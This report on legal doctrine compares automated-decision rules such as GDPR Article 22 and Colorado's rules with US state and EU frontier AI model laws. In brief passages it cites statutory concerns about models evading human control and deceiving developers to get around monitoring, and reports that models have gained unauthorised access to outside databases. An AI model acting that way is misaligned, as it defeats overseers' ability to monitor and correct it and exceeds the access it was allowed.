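# Legal doctrines carried over from automated-decision rules into frontier AI model law

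## Automated-decision rules and frontier model laws: the two bodies of law

Law on artificial intelligence in the European Union and the United States falls into two bodies. The older one, automated-decision rules, governs the use of software to make or shape decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan, a job interview, a tenancy or a welfare benefit. The newer one, frontier model laws, puts duties on developers of frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models, like the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These duties apply because of what the models can do, whatever people use them for.

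Automated-decision rules and frontier model laws share many tools, including assessments of likely harm, public disclosures, outside audits and human oversight, though often under different names. Several of these tools took shape around systems built for a single task, unlike frontier models. Whether a tool still works for frontier models depends on the assumptions its first users could make.

### Rules on automated decisions

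The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, contains the broadest of these rules. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human review, give their view and contest the decision. Other articles require the organisation to explain the logic involved and to assess the likely harms before it starts high-risk processing.

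The United States has no general law of this kind. Congress legislated field by field, mostly long before lenders and employers used machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and age. It also entitles refused applicants to an adverse action notice giving the specific reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 entitles applicants to know when a credit report contributed to a refusal and to dispute errors in it. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main employment statute. Since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, workers have been able to win under Title VII without proving intent if they show disparate impact, meaning unequal results between groups that the employer cannot justify. All these statutes apply whether a clerk or a model makes the decision.

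New York City's Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023, specifically regulates automated hiring tools. An employer may not screen candidates with such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates beforehand that it will use the tool.

The high-risk rules in the EU AI Act cover much of the same ground by regulating the product. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including employment, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services. The National Law Review notes that the list also includes credit assessment. Developers of these systems will have to manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep records and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Deployers, the organisations that use a system, will have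 their own duties.

None of this applies yet. The original date was 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, moved it back by sixteen months, because the technical standards that developers need were late and so were the national bodies meant to supervise them. The amendment appeared in the Official Journal nine days before the old deadline. With it in place, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the amending regulation give these dates:

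- 1 August 2024: the Act enters into force.
- 2 February 2025: definitions and the first prohibitions apply.
- 2 August 2025: duties on general-purpose AI models apply.
- 2 August 2026: most other rules apply, and enforcement begins, including for general-purpose models.
- 2 December 2026: a ban applies to systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material.
- 2 December 2027: the high-risk rules apply to the uses in Annex III.
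- 2 August 2028: the high-risk rules apply to AI inside regulated products.
- 2 August 2030: last date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply.

Developers that put a general-purpose model on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Because of the delay, a bank that scores loan applicants is still subject only to the GDPR and to credit and equality law, while frontier developers in Europe have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025. Some scoring systems may escape the high-risk duties permanently, because those duties will apply to a system already on the market in December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards or if it is meant for public authorities.

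### Laws on frontier models

The AI Act belongs to both bodies of law because it has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Every developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classifies as having systemic risk, must also test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

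A Code of Practice supplies the detail that the chapter lacks. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers can choose to sign the Code and use it to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Those that don't sign must show this some other way.

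In the United States, the states have led, beginning with California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to write safety protocols and build in a full shutdown capability before they began to train a covered model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it would also have required annual outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours. Penalties would have run to 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a $100 million training run, the minimum the bill covered, that comes to $10 million and $30 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and convened an expert working group instead.

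SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, came out of that group's report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, describes the bill as much narrower than its predecessor and built on transparency. The bill's central document is the frontier AI framework, in which a large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or very large property damage. The developer chooses what the framework contains but must follow it once it is published. Frontier developers of any size must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. The statute also protects employees who report dangers.

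New York came close to a stricter law. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025, barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. She signed on condition that the legislature amend it. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, the amendments of 27 March 2026 removed the bar on release, the annual audit, and the protections for employees, and cut the maximum penalty by 90%. The amended act resembles California's statute but has a shorter deadline for incident reports. New York also added an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. A large developer must keep a current disclosure statement on file with that office to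 operate a frontier model in the state.

Illinois followed with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A side-by-side comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) shows that most of its duties match those in California and New York. The exception is a yearly compliance audit by an independent third party, which no other state requires.

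| Law | Date | Coverage | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose chapter, with Code of Practice | Applies from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models; more duties where there is systemic risk | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary; for systemic risk, also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
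| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, annual audit, incident reports in 72 hours | Attorney General | 10% of computing cost, then 30% |
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025; in effect from 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports in 15 days, employee protections | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
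| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; amended 27 March 2026; in effect from 1 January 2027 | As in California | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports in 72 hours, disclosure statement | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services for disclosure statements | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed July 2026; in effect from 1 January 2027, framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | As in California | As in New York, plus annual audit and employee protections | Attorney General; state emergency management agency for disclosure statements | $1 million, then $3 million |

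The state penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that only just counts as large. The main penalty clauses in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* cover only large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also publish transparency reports and report incidents. All three statutes could also be short-lived. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, though Cooley notes that they stand until Congress or a court acts.

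### Five assumptions behind the older doctrines

No statute lists the assumptions on which automated-decision doctrines rest, but five recur:

1. The system has a known use.
2. Its use affects an identifiable person.
3. A measurable standard separates right results from wrong ones.
4. Some party controls the outcome.
5. Someone can put the harm right afterwards.

These five assumptions are the test used in the rest of this report. A legal tool from automated-decision rules suits frontier models to the extent that the assumptions it needs still hold for them. An adverse action notice, for example, is useless without an identifiable person to receive it, and a right of appeal achieves little if nobody can reverse the harm.

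In a hypothetical example, a bank uses a model to score applications for personal loans. The model uses an applicant's income, debts and repayment record to estimate the probability that she will default within two years. The bank lends when the probability is below 5%, so it turns down an applicant whose probability is 8%.

The use is known, since the model does one thing and the bank bought or built it for that purpose. The bank has the affected person's name and file, so it can write to her. It also has standards for judging the model. After two years it can check whether about 4% of the borrowers who scored 4% defaulted, and it can compare approval rates for men and women at any time. The default check uses real outcomes but is incomplete, because applicants whom the bank refused never get the chance to show that they would have repaid. Even if a vendor supplied the model, the bank controls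 the outcome, since it set the 5% line and a loan officer can overrule the score. If the 8% came from somebody else's unpaid debt in her file, the bank can correct the record, rerun the application and make the loan. She may have lost a purchase in the meantime, but money can make up for most of that.

Lending fits the five assumptions better than some other automated decisions do. A hiring tool predicts who will be a good employee, but the evidence for that is often a manager's rating, which may have the same bias an auditor is looking for. The assumption of a measurable standard therefore had problems well before frontier models arrived. The other four assumptions hold about as well for hiring as for lending.

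Unlike the systems that automated-decision rules cover, a frontier model has no single known use. The New York and Illinois statutes define the underlying kind of model as one "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks", so the lack of a fixed use is part of the definition. Developers must state a model's intended uses in the transparency report, but a list that runs from tutoring to software engineering gives an assessor little to test against. Instead of uses, the state laws name a few feared events: expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades control.

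The people at risk also can't be identified in advance. The state laws define catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or over a billion dollars of damage, from one incident. Those people need not be customers of the developer or have heard of it, and there is no decision about them to explain. Victims could be identified after an incident, but the New York and Illinois statutes give them no right to sue for a violation, so they would have to rely on other law.

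Both assumptions hold again once someone gives the model a specific use. If the bank uses a frontier model to score a loan file, there is again one use and one applicant, and the automated-decision rules apply to the bank as before. The assumptions don't fit the model before anyone has chosen a use for it, and frontier laws place most of their duties at that stage.

Only part of a measurable standard exists for frontier models. Developers can test whether a model breaks into a practice network or answers questions about pathogens, and they can score the results. But they have no record of past catastrophes to show what a score implies, whereas a bank can check its predictions against defaults. California's legislature left the choice of standards to the companies. According to the Assembly committee, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. *Trust but Verify*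 (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends that choice as a response to an evidence dilemma, in which early rules may entrench measures that do not work and late ones leave the public exposed. It argues that the statute's purpose is to generate the missing evidence. It also reports that some of the risks are no longer hypothetical, since models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Regulators can count such incidents, but the counts do not yet show where to draw the line between an acceptable model and an unacceptable one.

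Control over a frontier model is divided among its developer, its users and the companies that build products on it. The developer has considerable control, since it decides how to train the model, whom to serve and when to withdraw access. But it cannot withdraw access if it has released the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. Users decide what to ask for. Under the RAISE Act, a large developer can still argue that another person or factor was responsible for a harm, a defence that a bank could hardly raise about its own refusal of a loan. Control is most complete when a developer uses its own model internally, because the same company builds the model, runs it and sets its tasks. The statutes require large developers to assess internal use too, including the chance that a model gets around the company's oversight, which nobody has to consider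 with a bank's loan model.

The worst harms cannot be put right afterwards. An appeal cannot undo fifty deaths, and nobody can recall stolen or published weights. But frontier laws also cover some problems that can be corrected. One type of critical safety incident requires no injury. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer that catches this behaviour in time can still retrain the model or take it out of service.

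## How concepts moved from one body of law to the other

A legal tool can appear in both automated-decision rules and frontier laws for three reasons. The drafters of the newer law may have borrowed it from the older one. Both sets of drafters may have taken it from a third field, such as product safety or environmental law. Or they may have faced similar problems and reached similar answers separately. Borrowing deserves the closest look because a rule written for loan decisions may still depend on having a loan applicant.

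### Evidence of borrowing

The best evidence that a concept was borrowed is an official document that names the source. Shared wording is also evidence if it is distinctive. A shared requirement for "documentation" doesn't show borrowing, but two statutes are unlikely to have the same three-part definition in the same order by chance. If one bill contains both automated-decision and frontier-model rules, its drafters had both in mind, but they did not necessarily derive one from the other.

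Overlap among the people involved is the weakest evidence that concepts moved from one body of law to the other. In California, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 2930, a failed 2024 bill on automated decisions, and chaired the privacy committee that analysed SB 53. But SB 53 uses none of AB 2930's central terms, such as "consequential decision" and "algorithmic discrimination".

### The EU AI Act, draft by draft

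The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, note that the proposal took its conformity assessment from EU product safety law. In such an assessment, someone, often the maker, checks whether a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. Under the proposal, the requirements depended on the system's intended purpose. For example, software intended for ranking job applicants was high-risk, but similar software for ranking films was not. The proposal had no rules for systems without a particular purpose.

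The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then each amended the text. Governments take turns chairing the Council and writing its drafts, and Slovenia went first. In its draft of 29 November 2021, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), Slovenia argued that a general-purpose system has no intended purpose, so selling or using one should not trigger any duty under the Act. The draft's examples, quoted in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), include speech recognition and translation, which suggests that officials were thinking of components for other companies' products.

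Six months later France reversed the result by redefining "intended purpose". Under its draft of 13 May 2022, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), developers of general-purpose systems had to read the term as possible use in a high-risk setting. The draft could then apply, by article number, existing high-risk requirements on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, instructions for users, and accuracy and security. France left out two others, automatic logging and human oversight. A developer could avoid these requirements by ruling out every high-risk use in its instructions, unless it had reason to expect misuse. Small and medium-sized companies were exempt.

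No other draft borrowed so directly. A translation system might end up in a border post, a school or a recruitment agency, and its developer would have had to manage the risks of each. Under the Czech presidency that followed, a Council of the EU (2022) draft from that September replaced direct application with a promise that the Commission would later specify how the requirements should apply. The Council's agreed position, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2022), kept that solution and required the Commission to consult and study the effects first. The employers' federation BusinessEurope still objected, arguing that broad rules on general-purpose systems contradicted the logic of a law based on risky uses.

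The Council's position is dated 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT's release therefore cannot be why the Council took up general-purpose systems, though it helps explain what Parliament did next.

In 2023 the European Parliament drafted duties for AI models themselves, before anyone builds them into products, and called these models foundation models. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* gives the three-part definition: training on broad data at scale, design for "generality of output", and adaptability to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". The first part and most of the third come from a 2021 report by Stanford researchers, who coined the term. EU law did not keep Parliament's definition, but California's SB 53 defines a foundation model by the same three features in the same order, and New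 York and Illinois repeat the phrase about distinctive tasks.

In November 2023, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy objected to untested rules for foundation models and asked for codes of conduct instead. A note of 28 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), then merged the Council's article with Parliament's into a separate title on general-purpose models, with codes of practice as the means of compliance. This official note identifies both articles as sources of the new title, and one of them had begun as an extension of the high-risk rules.

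A later version, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dates from 6 December, three days before the political agreement. It narrowed the duty to evaluate models from all developers to those whose models pose systemic risk. It also added fundamental rights, already a main concern of the high-risk rules, to the definition of systemic risk, which had mentioned national security, public policy and public health. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) credits Parliament with bringing a rights agenda into what had been a product safety law, and describes the general-purpose rules as a track parallel to the older classification by use.

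The new track kept some of the old approach. Its duties on documentation, incident reports and security all have counterparts in the high-risk chapter. Intended purpose no longer triggers these duties, but developers must still list the model's intended tasks in their documentation.

The EU's description of systemic risk, by contrast, goes back to voluntary promises by developers and draws little on the Act's own list of high-risk uses. The December text credits "international approaches" for its list of risks, which runs from chemical and biological weapons to models that copy themselves. Most of the list matches, nearly word for word, a code of conduct that the G7 governments issued on 30 October 2023, including its closing item about a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city". The G7 list repeats many of the risks that seven American companies had promised the White House in July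 2023 they would test for.

### Bills that held both kinds of rule

Colorado's SB 24-205, which the state repealed in 2026, is known as the first broad US state law on automated decisions. The version Senator Robert Rodriguez introduced in April 2024 also had a section on general-purpose models. That section gave developers the same basic duties as the general-purpose chapter of the EU AI Act, including the duty to have a copyright policy. The European Parliament had approved the Act that March. An early text of Connecticut's SB 2, from the same year, had a matching section.

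The copyright policy suggests that the drafters were working from the European text. Copyright is a federal matter in the United States, so a state bill about discrimination in hiring and lending had no other obvious reason to mention it. Rodriguez and Connecticut's sponsor, Senator James Maroney, also belonged to the same working group of state legislators, which the Future of Privacy Forum convened.

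Colorado and Connecticut each considered a bill on automated decisions that included rules for general-purpose models, but neither set of rules became law. Colorado's legislature removed them before passing its bill, and Connecticut's bill died in the House after the Senate approved it. The frontier model laws that did pass developed from separate bills, the first of which was California's SB 1047.

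Canada tried to add general-purpose systems to a bill that was already before Parliament. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, covered "high-impact" systems but did not specify which systems those were. In late 2023 the responsible minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that listed classes of high-impact use, including employment decisions. The amendments also added separate duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. Champagne gave alignment with the EU AI Act as one of his aims, which shows that the EU Act influenced the Canadian proposal. The bill died in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended.

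South Korea enacted the kind of law that Canada had attempted. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. One set of duties applies to high-impact AI in areas such as hiring and loan screening. Another requires developers of models trained with compute above a threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and to monitor safety incidents. The EU also bases the first kind of duty on use and the second on training compute, so European influence is likely. But the presence of both kinds in one statute does not show that either came from the other.

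### China's algorithm filing

China has the most explicit reuse of an older tool. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require online services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Providers must submit the algorithm's type, its field of application and a self-assessment, among other things, within ten working days of starting the service. The rules also resemble automated-decision law elsewhere, since they let users switch off personalised recommendations and restrict algorithms that schedule delivery workers or set different prices for different customers.

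When China regulated generative AI in August 2023, it reused the filing duty from its 2022 rules. Article 17 of the interim measures cites those rules by name and requires providers of generative services with the same power over public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file under them. Authorities have since added a more demanding review for large language models that includes testing the models' answers.

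The filing duty carried over easily because it depended on a service's influence over the public rather than on a decision about an individual. A chatbot can have that influence as readily as a news feed. China's rules still apply mainly to services offered to the public, unlike frontier laws that also cover a developer's internal use of a model.

### Risk regulation as a common ancestor

In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argues that lawmakers have converged on risk regulation, which tries to reduce a technology's overall harm in advance instead of compensating injured people afterwards. Her explanation requires no borrowing between the two bodies of law. She compared the GDPR, the draft AI Act, two unenacted American bills on automated decisions, and a voluntary risk management framework from the US National Institute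 of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Risk regulators in other fields can ban or license a product, require its maker to assess and reduce risks, or monitor it after it goes on sale. Kaminski found that AI laws rely mostly on assessment and mitigation, much of which companies supervise themselves. In *The Developing Law of AI* (2023), she attributes part of this approach's appeal to a comparison between AI harms and pollution. Both can affect many people, be hard to trace to a cause, and remain only risks for a long time.

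Her articles predate the frontier statutes, but her account fits them well. The reasoning about dispersed future harm applies more strongly to a catastrophe than to a refused loan. New York also dropped its ban on release, which matches her finding that AI laws tend to leave out the strictest tools.

Risk regulation is a very broad category that includes rules on food additives, toxic chemicals and new drugs, so it would be surprising if frontier AI laws fell outside it. Belonging to this category explains why both bodies of law contain risk assessments, but it cannot show whether one assessment came from the other.

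Kaminski traces the impact assessment to three origins. In US environmental law, an agency publishes its assessment before a project begins so that the public can debate it. In the GDPR and the draft AI Act, the assessment is a weakened form of licensing, in which the company does the analysis and answers to a regulator. In corporate risk management, the model for NIST's framework, it is an internal process that continues as long as the product is in use. She warns that a legal tool with the same name in two places "is not necessarily the same tool".

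By this classification, the frontier AI framework in the US state laws belongs mainly to corporate risk management, since the company writes and revises it. The duty to publish is closer to environmental law. Kaminski notes that publication can conflict with risk management, because companies may examine their risks less frankly if outsiders will read the result. California compromises by requiring developers to publish their frameworks but letting them redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

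### Sources outside automated-decision rules

The frontier AI framework also has a more immediate source in documents that the companies had already written. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for models that reached higher levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that same month, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

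SB 53 makes the voluntary Seoul frameworks compulsory, with much the same contents, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the security of model weights. But it omits the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be kept below the thresholds. A developer that exceeds its own thresholds violates the statute only if its framework committed it to act and it failed to do so.

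A related group of people made the case for government rules. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards, reports to regulators, protection for whistleblowers and enforcement powers, with licences as an option for the most dangerous activities. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities were help with biological or chemical weapons, tailored disinformation, cyberattacks and evasion of human control. All but disinformation have close counterparts in the state laws' definitions of catastrophic risk.

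Anderljung and colleagues took their precedents mostly from industries in which accidents or fraud can harm many people at once. Air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking were their examples for licensing, and US securities law was their example for compulsory disclosure. They cited the GDPR as an example of a regulator's power to obtain information, a power that has little to do with automated decisions. They avoided the term "general-purpose AI" so that readers would not confuse their subject with the EU's.

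Comparisons with nuclear power and aviation have influenced arguments more than statutes, mainly by supplying a reason to regulate before an accident. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends aviation's practice of documenting software throughout its life and having outsiders validate it. From nuclear law it takes the principle that an operator stays liable for harm by third parties if its own security was inadequate. New York's RAISE Act, by contrast, lets a developer argue that somebody else was responsible, and no state has adopted a licence for frontier models.

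SB 53 took some of its rules from existing whistleblower law. California's Labor Code already barred employers from punishing workers who report a violation of law. SB 53 adds a chapter to that code for employees who work on safety at frontier developers. The chapter also protects reports of a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. It keeps the existing rule on proof. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the employer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

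### Borrowed tools and lookalikes

The EU and China borrowed concepts for their AI model rules from rules about how AI is used, and this borrowing is well documented. In the US states, most of the evidence points to company practice, other frontier laws and employment law as the sources.

| Tool in frontier or generative AI law | Nearest older counterpart | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| EU documentation and information for companies that build on a model | Documentation and instructions for high-risk systems | Borrowed; the 2022 draft applied the older articles by number |
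| EU incident reports and security duties | Similar duties for high-risk systems | Probably borrowed within the same Act; the older versions draw on product safety law |
| EU list of systemic risks | List of high-risk uses | Not borrowed; the wording comes from company promises by way of the G7 |
| China's filing duty for generative AI | Filing duty for recommendation algorithms | Borrowed by express reference |
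| US states' definition of a foundation model | None | Borrowed from the European Parliament's 2023 draft |
| US states' frontier AI framework | Impact assessment | Lookalike with a distant common ancestor; the direct source is company frameworks |
| California's employee protections | None | Borrowed from general whistleblower law |
| Illinois's yearly compliance audit | New York City's bias audit | Lookalike; one checks a company's procedures, the other compares results between groups |

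## Deciding what is covered: significant decisions, intended uses and computing thresholds

Automated-decision rules apply when someone uses software to make an important decision about a person, whereas US frontier AI laws apply when a developer trains a model with more than a set amount of computation.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies three conditions in Article 22 of the GDPR: a decision about an individual, solely automated processing, and legal or similarly significant effects. A decision with real human involvement falls outside Article 22.

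In 2017, EU data protection authorities proposed defining a legal effect as a change in a person's legal status or rights, including rights under a contract. Their draft guidelines gave the example of a phone company that automatically disconnects a customer who forgot to pay before going on holiday. CIPL (2017), a data policy think tank, accepted the definition but wanted the authorities to reconsider the example. The GDPR's preamble, quoted in a commentary on Mondaq, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention as typical cases of "similarly significant" effects.

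It was less clear whether the article covered companies that produce scores for others to use. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to meet their payments and passes the figure to lenders. A lender refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA maintained that the lender had made the decision and that the score was only preparation for it.

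The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected that argument in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (case C-634/21). It held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's main reason, that companies could otherwise get around Article 22 and leave a gap in legal protection. SCHUFA, which could explain the score, would have owed the applicant nothing, and the lender usually cannot explain a score it did not calculate.

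The court set no numerical test for "strongly". It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* describes the weight of the score as particularly significant for the judgment. A lender that gives a score modest weight among several other factors may therefore be outside the ruling.

*SCHUFA* shifted the rule on automated decisions from the lender to the company that supplies the credit score. Extending the rule to the developer of a general-purpose model would be hard because, unlike SCHUFA, which had scored the loan applicant OQ, the developer calculates nothing about a person until a customer supplies that person's name and file.

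### Colorado's consequential decisions

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces the state's 2024 act from 1 January 2027, covers decisions that a human makes with a machine's help as well as fully automated ones. It defines a consequential decision as one about a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation for education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. A decision about price also counts if the terms are likely to limit the person's access. Advertising, search, content moderation and routine scheduling do not count.

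The software must also "materially influence" the decision, which means its output must be more than a de minimis (trivial) factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two readings of this test for public comment.

| | Standard 1 (broad) | Standard 2 (narrow) |
|---|---|---|
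| What makes a factor trivial | It has only a trifling or incidental effect on the outcome | It is not a substantial factor in the decision |
| Effect of other factors | Their greater importance alone does not make the output trivial | The output may be trivial if independent factors played a significantly larger role |
| Evidence that the software did not materially influence the decision | The decision-maker recorded a judgement before seeing the output, never saw it, decided against it, or applied a fixed criterion such as a grade cut-off | A decision-maker with the necessary knowledge and authority reviewed substantial other information, and the outcome fits that information |

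Under both drafts, the state would presume material influence if the software produced a score, rank or prediction about the person, the decision-maker saw it or used it to screen candidates, and the decision was consistent with it. Suppose a recruiter reads forty applications with a score printed on each and interviews the people with the highest scores. She would struggle to rebut the presumption under the broad standard, because she saw the scores before forming a view. She could rebut it under the narrow standard by showing that she had studied the applications and that they supported her choice.

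Businesses preferred the narrow standard. AFSA (2026), an association of lenders, supported it but complained about the cost of the rules as a whole. One unnamed member estimated that compliance for adverse employment decisions alone would take four to six months and over $200,000, for ten to fifteen decisions a year. By that one estimate, the cost is at least $13,000 per decision in the first year, most of it for setup. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, asked for a presumption that general-purpose AI tools do not trigger the act where a human keeps full authority over the decision.

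The department chose the narrow standard in an interim draft of 6 October, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber welcomed the choice but objected to the presumption. It argued that agreement between a tool and a reviewer is only a correlation, and that the rule would still cover a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool.

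The statute requires influence, and the Chamber is right that agreement does not prove it. But the employer can rebut the presumption, and usually only the employer has the records that show how it decided. Without a presumption, the attorney general would have to prove how a recruiter reached a decision. The privacy organisation EPIC and two other consumer groups objected, by contrast, that the draft rules still gave deployers ways to avoid responsibility. The attorney general must adopt final rules before the act takes effect.

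California's rules on automated decisions, which start to apply on the same day, have a higher threshold. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the software must "substantially replace" human decision-making. A business is not covered if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Colorado's narrow standard uses much the same factors. Its statute is broader than California's rules, but the interim draft brings the two closer in practice.

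### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU AI Act relies on a list instead of a general test of significance. Annex III names particular uses, such as filtering job applications, in eight areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, and justice and democratic processes. A developer can therefore check whether its product's use is listed, but an unlisted harmful use stays outside the high-risk rules until the EU adds it.

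The list still depends on intended purpose. Article 6(3) also exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task and does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. Colorado's "materially influence" closely matches this wording and may also have been borrowed from Europe, since Senator Rodriguez sponsored both the 2024 and 2026 bills.

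### Training compute and revenue

The American frontier laws cover a foundation model if its developer used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train it, including those used in later modifications. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. Under the Illinois act, a "frontier developer" is anyone who trains or starts to train such a model, so a company can be covered before its model exists.

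Engineers often estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text from which it learns. The 6 is a count of operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it. For a model with 300 billion parameters and 60 trillion tokens, the estimate is:

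6 × (3 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^13) = 1.08 × 10^26

This model is 8% over the American threshold. If its developer had stopped at 55 trillion tokens, the total would have been 9.9 × 10^25 and the state frontier laws would not have applied. Users would probably not notice the difference between the two models.

Both versions exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by a wide margin. The EU threshold only creates a presumption that a model has systemic risk, and the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on grounds that include its capabilities and number of users. The American definition doesn't allow exceptions for models above its threshold or the addition of models below it.

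The $500 million revenue test for large frontier developers includes affiliates' revenue and is based on the previous calendar year. Revenue roughly indicates whether a developer can afford a compliance department, but it has little to do with how dangerous the developer's models are. A retailer with $1 billion in sales would count as large if it trained a frontier model, even if it earned nothing from AI. A new laboratory that had raised $5 billion from investors but sold nothing would not count as large, so it would not have to write a frontier AI framework.

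### Catastrophic risk and systemic risk

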